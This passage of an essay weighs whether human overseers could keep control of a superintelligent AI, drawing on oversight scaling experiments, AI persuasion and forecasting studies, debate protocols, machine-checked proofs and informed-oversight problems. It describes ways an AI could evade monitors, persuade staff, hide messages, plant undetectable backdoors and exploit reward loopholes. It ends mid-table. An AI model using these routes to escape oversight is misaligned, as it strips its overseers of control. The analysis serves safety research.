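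| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI escaping in a story that a third model narrates | Guards improved, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

The best result is much worse than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates.

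Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from lines fitted to their results. They assumed that the overseer may use a chain of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. If a Guard would lead an equally capable Houdini by 400 points in some game, and each point of general ability is worth one point in that game, the Guard wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points more capable. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four checks, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. The figures in the table use the best number of checks for each game. If the game favours Houdini even between equals, the calculations suggest that a single check is best, because a longer chain mostly adds chances to fail.

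The slopes are more informative than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Houdinis did about as well as less capable ones, so the result depended on the Guard's ability and hardly at all on the gap between the two. This is a problem for premise 2, which concerns only which side is ahead. In Backdoor Code, where greater ability helped Houdini most, stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked but no better at hiding a working flaw. Engels and colleagues advise overseers to look for arrangements in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from intelligence than its opponent.

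These results don't show what a 400-point gap would mean for people overseeing a superintelligence. By the formula, voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, but they may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out. Engels and colleagues suspect that such preferences explain some of the weaker models' departures from the curve. No human has an Arena rating, and we don't know where a superintelligence would fall on the scale. The models were also playing assigned roles, and a model that narrates an escape well may not be able to carry one out. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the slopes may be different for current ones.

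### Giving the weaker side a rook

Chess shows more directly how resources can make up for a lack of skill, because the stronger player can start without a piece. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, runs bots that play people this way. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports 31 slow games in which the engine gave up a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, which is strong club level. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine moved at blitz speed on a home computer. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, estimated that in a slow game the engine would be evenly matched with someone rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook, and about 2600 if it gave up a knight.

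Suppose the engine is rated 3500 on the human scale. On level terms, a player rated 2400 could expect to score one point in about 560 games. With the advantage of a rook, the same player could expect one point in two games, so the rook is worth about 1,100 rating points. The engine's true rating is uncertain because it rarely loses to people on level terms, but a rook evidently makes up for a very large difference in skill.

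Extra thinking time also helps the humans a lot. In blitz, with about three minutes per player, the engine gave a rook to grandmasters from the world's top 50 and still won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Those results correspond to a rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem, so slower play was worth roughly 600 points to the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an even larger handicap, in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. It scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, most of them International Masters. When players got one extra second per move, its performance fell by over a hundred points, although by then many of them had also had practice. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually beat it 20 to 14, and no other player managed even an equal score at that speed.

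The weaker side has to use its advantage well. In Jerusalem, every player who beat the engine at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with an accuracy over 90%. A handicap that was once enough can also become too small. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, with an extra knight, won six games against the engine, lost two and drew two. The developers then trained a network specifically for games with a handicap. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won only one game with an extra knight, lost six and drew seven, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, as Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

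People who oversee an AI system start with a far larger advantage than a chess player who is given an extra rook against an engine, since they own the machines and control the electricity. But a chess engine can't win over its opponent's pieces or bring in new ones from outside the game. An AI agent might earn money or persuade an employee to help it, so its overseers' advantage could shrink without any open conflict.

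Unlike a chess player trying to win, an overseer can often settle for a draw. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because the engine would usually allow a repetition while it was still far behind. A draw would satisfy an overseer who only wants things to stay as they are, but an agent with no interest in a draw would not offer one.

### A blind spot in a superhuman player

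The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet much weaker players can beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained other programs solely to defeat it. The most successful one led KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. This program could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

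The adversaries were bad at Go in every other respect, and human amateurs could beat them easily. So an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. No Elo ratings can describe this, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Critics of premise 2 doubt that intelligence is a single scale, and their doubt is justified even within Go.

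KataGo's developer responded to the attacks by training the program on positions from them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added positions from that adversary to the training, and another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when it searched 65,536 positions per move. The training helped, since the attacks had worked better against the undefended program, but it did not remove the weakness. Like the shop owner with his list, the developer was patching holes, but this time the side doing the patching had the stronger player.

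A blind spot like this gives an overseer some hope of stopping an agent that is better at almost everything. But the researchers found it under favourable conditions, because they could play a fixed copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it neither learned from its defeats nor played differently when tested. An overseer who has a copy of the agent can arrange something similar, but an agent that keeps learning, or behaves differently when tested, would be harder to study. People have blind spots too, and an agent that talks to millions of people has many chances to find those blind spots.

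### Capability and power

If a rook is worth 1,100 points, who wins depends on the pieces as well as the players. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they replace "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. People gained most of their power from tools and from drawing on other minds, without any improvement in their brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who also have AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people. Kapoor has also argued, in an interview summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to gain real power.

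This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a high rating that an AI would control the world. It is less effective against versions of the argument in which institutions do choose to hand over power, one decision at a time, because the machines perform better. It also assumes that people control the AI that is helping them.

Another limit emerged in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what the essay said about jobs but not what it said about risk. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan granted that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They prefer to meet that danger with resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than with a single chokepoint such as restrictions on which models companies may release. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but an agent acting on its own could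 also skip the slow process.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines will gain a large lead, at least outside games like chess. They think that some important tasks have a high irreducible error, because the outcomes depend partly on chance, and that trained people already perform close to the limit, or near the upper plateau in the terms of Engels and colleagues. In their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they named forecasting and persuasion as two such tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's predictions about both tasks as already false or soon to be. The evidence from 2026 is worse for the persuasion prediction than for the forecasting one.

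### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, led by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

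All the human persuaders except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Most came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

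| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none did better than the AI average. So trained people were not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversation.

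Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

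Requiring the agent to keep its case short and wait between messages would have removed the whole advantage in this experiment. An overseer can enforce this rule without judging any of the arguments, but will also learn less from an honest agent.

The persuasion had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fading matters little if the agent needs only one decision, such as permission to skip a check, but an agent that needed lasting support would have to keep persuading people.

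In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person. Professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, raised them by about 7 pence. This was the study's closest test of whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests, but it was a weak one, since participants only gave pennies to a good cause. The experiments also banned pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, so they didn't compare AI with people assisted by AI, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor consider most relevant. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent more access has more at stake, and more reason for suspicion, than a survey participant discussing policy with a stranger.

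### Forecasting

Forecasting bots have caught up with professionals but have not clearly passed them. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a tournament in which bots and a team of ten professionals answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and scores them against the professionals' combined forecasts. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

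| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

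Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same article cites a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on another set of questions. A year earlier the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he says that they are now close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

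A contestant's rank in an open contest depends heavily on who else enters. In the spring cup, a simple bot that Metaculus runs came 33rd against a field of 1,130 people, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The contest between the two teams is better evidence, because both sides answer the same questions and the professionals have a track record.

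Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since the bots have roughly matched humans but not outperformed them. But the bots' jump from −20 to nearly zero in about a year is consistent both with leveling off at the human limit and with going on to pass it. A few more seasons should show which is happening.

Even a large lead in forecasting skill may only let an agent forecast further ahead. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a fivefold gain, but in chaotic systems further gains soon become very hard to achieve.

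A small lead can still be useful when irreducible error is high. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even bet has almost no advantage on any one of them, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets of equal size. An agent that trades, negotiates or makes requests thousands of times a day could therefore benefit from a lead too small to show up in a tournament of 99 questions. An agent that needs a single large gamble to succeed would gain very little from the same lead.

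## Checking work one could not have done

An overseer who would lose to an agent at chess, forecasting or argument may still be able to check the agent's work, because checking work is often much easier than producing it. Someone who has never managed to solve a sudoku can check a solution by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed clues. The difference in difficulty grows with the size of the puzzle. A computer can check all 300 rows, columns and boxes of a 100-by-100 sudoku in an instant, but every known method of solving such puzzles can take time that grows exponentially with their size.

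This is the strongest theoretical reply to the argument for loss of control. If it works, premise 1 is too strong, because an overseer who can check each result doesn't have to foresee how the agent will reach it. The reply assumes that some problems are harder to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on 26 October. If the disproof is correct, some of these problems are easier than experts had thought, but solving them may still be far harder than checking their answers.

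### Interactive proofs

Proving that a sudoku has no solution is harder than proving that it has one, because there is no completed grid to show and a list of every failed attempt could be too long to read. In the mid-1980s, computer scientists found that a series of questions and answers can sometimes replace a written proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying.

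Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson gave the standard example, which concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. It is harder to show that they are not, since two graphs with 30 points have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible relabellings to rule out. Instead of going through them, the verifier can do the following:

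1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Shuffle the labels of the chosen graph at random and send the result to the prover.
3. Ask the prover which of the two graphs it came from.
4. Reject the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise start again with a new coin toss.

If the graphs differ in more than their labels, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited power can always tell which. If they are the same up to relabelling, a shuffled copy of the first is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the second, so the prover can only guess the result of the coin flip. A false claim passes one round with probability 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

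Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover here, because the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which graph the coin picked. The verifier only tosses coins and shuffles labels, and never learns how the graphs differ. But the coin tosses have to stay secret, because a prover that could read them from the verifier's memory would answer correctly every time, even when lying.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs can settle every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. These problems include working out which player would win under perfect play in many board games. The method turns the claim into one about polynomials and tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so a verifier who picks one of a billion values at random has at most a 1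 in 100 million chance of missing the difference.

These theorems are less useful to an overseer than they look. Even an honest prover may need more computing power than any real agent will ever have. The theorems also apply only to exact mathematical statements, and most of what an overseer wants to know does not take that form.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to check answers to questions that depend on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable person decides which one won. Each system gains only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

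The judge does not have to check all the work, because the debaters narrow the dispute. Suppose A claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps, and B disagrees. A states the value it had reached halfway. If B says this value is wrong, they look for the error in the first half, and otherwise in the second. They keep halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who says that a function in a large program returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function, and the two end up disagreeing about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without reading the program.

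Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge can get correct answers to much harder questions by judging a debate between two systems than by checking a single system's argument, if both debaters play perfectly. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge correctly answers the small question left at the end of the debate. A developer would also have to train debaters that play well, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

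Debaters with limited computing power run into what researchers call obfuscated arguments. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Fast tests can show B within seconds that the number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A argues that the number has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges that together cover every possibility. B knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which, and no known method could do that on today's computers in a reasonable time. A can make this argument without knowing which claim is false. Such arguments appeared unplanned in experiments in 2020.

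Prover–estimator debate gives B an easier job. The prover, A, splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator, B, gives each one a probability. A must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim. In the example, B can say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. That is a fair estimate for anyone who doesn't know where the factor is, so A can't expect to gain by disputing it.

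The drawback is that an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A's argument isn't stable, because it needs all 1,000 claims to be true, and lowering the probability of each by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to undermine it. The same argument would fail for a number that really was prime, and A would have to find a more stable one. The protocol therefore tends to err by rejecting sound work.

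Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, so only the judge in this theorem is weak. An overseer would still have to find a strong estimator and make sure it was trying to win. A guarantee that holds on average also allows rare failures, which is a serious weakness if one of them could be irreversible. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it misdefined stability, a mistake that three of the researchers later found and corrected.

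*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who answer truthfully and follow the rules may still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

### How weaker judges do

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and then people who couldn't read the story answered the question. They were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But the debaters' advantage was access to the text rather than greater ability. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones. Debate helped when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

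Later studies haven't settled the matter. Two studies from 2025 reached different results. Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told people that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall benefit from the simple oversight methods they tested. In one of their experiments, people who looked up the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia's group also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In the debates run by Engels and colleagues, judges did barely better than chance when the gap in ability was large.

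Training a model can also lead its judge to make more mistakes. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained small language models to produce answers that people would approve of, then gave people between three and ten minutes to evaluate each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and by 18 on programming tasks. Developers have since made more use of rewards based on checks a computer can run, such as a set of tests. A model can't pass these tests by being persuasive, but the reward hacking that METR and others found shows that it can exploit a badly written one.

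In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without copying its errors. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak labels scores 75%, it has recovered half of the gap.

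That was about the usual result on language tasks, and it rose to nearly 80% when training encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers over the labels. On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to what an overseer needs, plain training recovered only about 10%. Chen and colleagues have since brought the idea much closer to practice with an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a stronger model. In both cases the stronger model had no reason to resist. An agent that preferred its own aims, if allowed to override its supervisor's labels, might ignore correct ones.

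### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive an argument is. In the programming language Lean, people or machines can write definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel could never have found most of these proofs, but unless it has a bug, no prover, however intelligent, can get an invalid step past it.

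On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, which let mathematicians be almost certain that the formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms.

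They can be less certain that the statement is the one they care about. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel checks proofs but not statements. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. The constant in one of the proof's bounds could vary between packings, although the intended claim needed a single constant for all of them. This happened even though the people involved were careful and nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

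More software can't remove this problem entirely. A program can compare a formal statement with a mathematician's question only after someone has translated the question into formal terms, and then someone has to check that translation. Eventually a person has to read a formal sentence and decide whether it says what they meant.

A person may need to read only a small part of a formal proof, but reading that part takes an expert. Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The statements a person needed to read made up only 0.263% of the code, but they depended on 218 definitions written specially for them, which the reader would also have to check. OpenAI described the work in its records as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human specialist had confirmed the statements.

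One of the ten, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later. A critic said the construction failed one of the conjecture's conditions. Others found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself looked machine-written, and some onlookers asked language models who was right. In effect, the debate had no judge who could follow it. In May, by contrast, five mathematicians had published a readable version of another OpenAI result on the day it was announced, and their field accepted the result within weeks.

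A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

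Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one bound uses four extra derivatives in the paper, but the corresponding Lean result needs five. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters much more to an overseer who reads the written proof as an account of how the agent reached its result.

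According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed that proof to be correct but got almost no insight from its 166 pages. Some of the difficulty may come from how such models write. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Lean proofs from OpenAI with those in Lean's main library. Intermediate claims, which usually make a proof shorter, made it longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of the library's. So a checker can establish a result without closing the abstraction gap, which is enough for an overseer who needs only the result.

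Experts have to check every part of the October manuscripts that lack Lean versions. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

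Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI said it had an important proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was keeping all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Models now produce such work faster than specialists can read it, so part of the learning-speed gap becomes a backlog of unchecked claims.

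Machines can shorten the queue of work waiting to be checked. *KAPPA* (2026) tested language-model agents that used Lean on the original versions of three published statistics papers that were later corrected. The agents found every error listed in the corrections, at the step where the correction placed it. A single agent without the full procedure also found these errors, but reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. The study covered 42 results in seven papers, which is too few to estimate how often such a checker fails. A person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the paper.

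### Where checking fails

Overseers can often use the same method outside mathematics. They can refuse to run a program unless the agent supplies a proof that the program never sends data outside a network. This works despite the undecidability argument of Alfonseca and colleagues, because the overseers can reject any program that arrives without a proof. But they can't ask for a proof that an agent will never manipulate the staff until someone has defined manipulation exactly. Even then, an agent that wanted to manipulate the staff could look for a way to do it that the definition left out, as the shop's agent did with its owner's list.

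A proof about a physical system also covers only a model of that system. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for how wind could make the deck twist. The bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, and rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the danger. When a harm takes years to appear, an overseer who has to decide today can check only a prediction, so the prediction gap matters again unless the overseer can approve the action on a small scale and reverse it later.

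Some properties are hidden even from an overseer who is smarter than the agent. A one-way function is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The standard function SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. In an example from *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), the overseer wants a string that such a function does not produce from any short input beginning with 111. The agent provides a string, and the overseer has to decide whether to reward the agent. If the rest of the input could be any 100 bits, there are about 10^30 inputs to try, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion a second.

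The agent knows how it made the string, and the overseer doesn't. The agent would have this advantage even if the overseer were equally or more intelligent, because it comes from having produced the work. It therefore isn't evidence for premise 2, but it does weaken checking as a reply to premise 1. The same difficulty affects real software. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, and her colleagues showed how someone who trains a classifier could plant a secret trigger in it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody with realistic computing power could find the trigger by trying inputs.

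Whether an overseer can check an agent's work depends partly on whether an innocent agent could prove its innocence. A reply published with Arbital's *Informed oversight* compares two cases. If the overseer wants part of a sudoku that fits a complete solution, it may be unable to tell whether the agent's part does, but the agent can settle the question by showing the rest. If the overseer wants a picture of a cat with no secret message in it, only a guilty agent could settle the question, by revealing the message. The overseer then needs someone else who knows about the message and wants to expose it. A rival debater would want to, but may be no better than the overseer at finding the message.

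jessicat considers two remedies. The overseer could make the agent generate its string by a provably random process, which would work for the string but probably not for problems very different from it. Or it could watch how the agent thinks as well as what it produces. It would then have all of the agent's information, but it would also have to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

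## Whether the gaps add up to a difference in kind

Premise 4 of the argument for loss of control is that the gaps reinforce one another, so an overseer who could cope with any one of them can't cope with all four. Some writers go further and expect the gaps to make a superintelligent agent as different from people as people are from apes. That claim needs separate evidence, because gaps can reinforce one another and still leave a lead that a large enough team could overcome.

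### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence outperforms people by thinking faster, collective superintelligence by combining many minds, and quality superintelligence by thinking better. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of his book, the collective kind does best at work it can divide up, and the quality kind can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Sotala reports that Bostrom illustrates quality with animals that never reach human levels of ability, however intensely people train them.

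Bostrom thinks the three kinds differ in "direct reach", which is what each can do with its existing abilities, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind might spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better one. One kind can therefore stand in for another only if it has the hardware and the freedom to build it, and an overseer may be able to withhold both. AI companies also rely on indirect reach, since each is a group of human minds trying to build a better one.

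In the short run, the kinds are poor substitutes for one another. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would. *Superintelligence 5* also points out that companies react more slowly than the people in them, unless they have planned the response. Hiring more staff therefore helps an overseer make up for an agent's speed only where the work can be divided.

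### More time, people or tools

A gap is a difference in kind if giving the weaker side more time, helpers or tools would not close it. A computer multiplies two 300-digit numbers in a tiny fraction of a second. The method children learn at school takes 90,000 one-digit multiplications, so a careful person who did one every two seconds would need at least 50 hours. That gap is enormous, but it is a difference of degree because the person can finish with enough time. A chimpanzee with 50 years, a thousand companions and a pocket calculator would still not produce the answer, so that gap is a difference in kind.

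The test needs to include a deadline, because a gap that is only a difference of degree when there is plenty of time can be, for practical purposes, a difference in kind when there isn't. Fifty hours is acceptable for an annual audit but useless for a decision due in five minutes. The universality argument therefore doesn't settle the matter for an overseer.

The test should also allow only tools that the overseer already has good reason to trust. A proof checker qualifies, but an AI debater qualifies only if something other than its own assurances keeps it honest. If the overseer could use a second superintelligent agent, hardly any gap would be one of kind, but the overseer would then have to control that agent too. Finally, the test should be applied to the task of oversight, because a gap can be one of kind for producing a piece of work and one of degree for checking it.

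### How one gap might widen the next

Premise 4 suggests that faster learning gives the agent new concepts, that these concepts improve its predictions, and that better predictions help it find ways around limits. The evidence is weaker for the later steps.

AlphaZero is the best evidence that fast learning produces new concepts, since in nine hours it learned patterns that seem absent from grandmasters' games. But it got its feedback instantly, and an agent that learns from slow physical tests would have to wait for the results, as in Luuk's model.

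There is good evidence that better concepts lead to better predictions in people. Sotala draws on research showing that novices weigh many options and often still do badly, because they don't know which features of a situation matter. Experts recognise the type of situation, so they know what to expect next and what would be a sign of trouble. The evidence about machines is mixed. Forecasting bots draw on far more text than any professional could read, but in 2026 they only matched the professionals. Sotala accepts that the world's unpredictability limits every forecaster, but sees no reason to think that people are close to that limit.

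Almost nobody has tested whether better prediction is what lets agents find ways around limits. Studies of cheating show that capable models find loopholes, but not that they do so by predicting their overseers. The programs that beat KataGo found its blind spot by playing against it repeatedly. An overseer who inspects at random can also prevent better prediction from helping an agent get around limits.

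The chain becomes a loop only if the agent uses those routes to get more data, computing power or freedom to learn. That step depends on access at least as much as on intelligence, so it is probably the easiest for an overseer to block.

Even a complete feedback loop may not produce runaway growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. Suppose the four links above each have an elasticity of 0.8. A 1% improvement in learning then leads to a further 0.41% after one trip round the loop and 0.17% after two, and the total settles at about 1.7%. The gaps reinforce one another, but each gain is smaller than the last. If each elasticity is 1.1, each gain is almost 1.5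 times the previous one, and the gains keep growing until a link weakens. A single weak link can be enough to prevent this growth. Three links of 1.2 and one of 0.5 have a product of 0.86, which is below 1, so the gains shrink with each trip.

No one has measured these elasticities for the four gaps. It is reasonable to believe that the gaps reinforce one another to some extent, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so without limit.

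### Three ways to combine advantages

Suppose an agent is three times as good as its overseer at prediction, abstraction and learning, but no better at getting around limits. The size of its overall lead depends on how we combine these four ratios.

| Rule | Overall advantage | What it assumes | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
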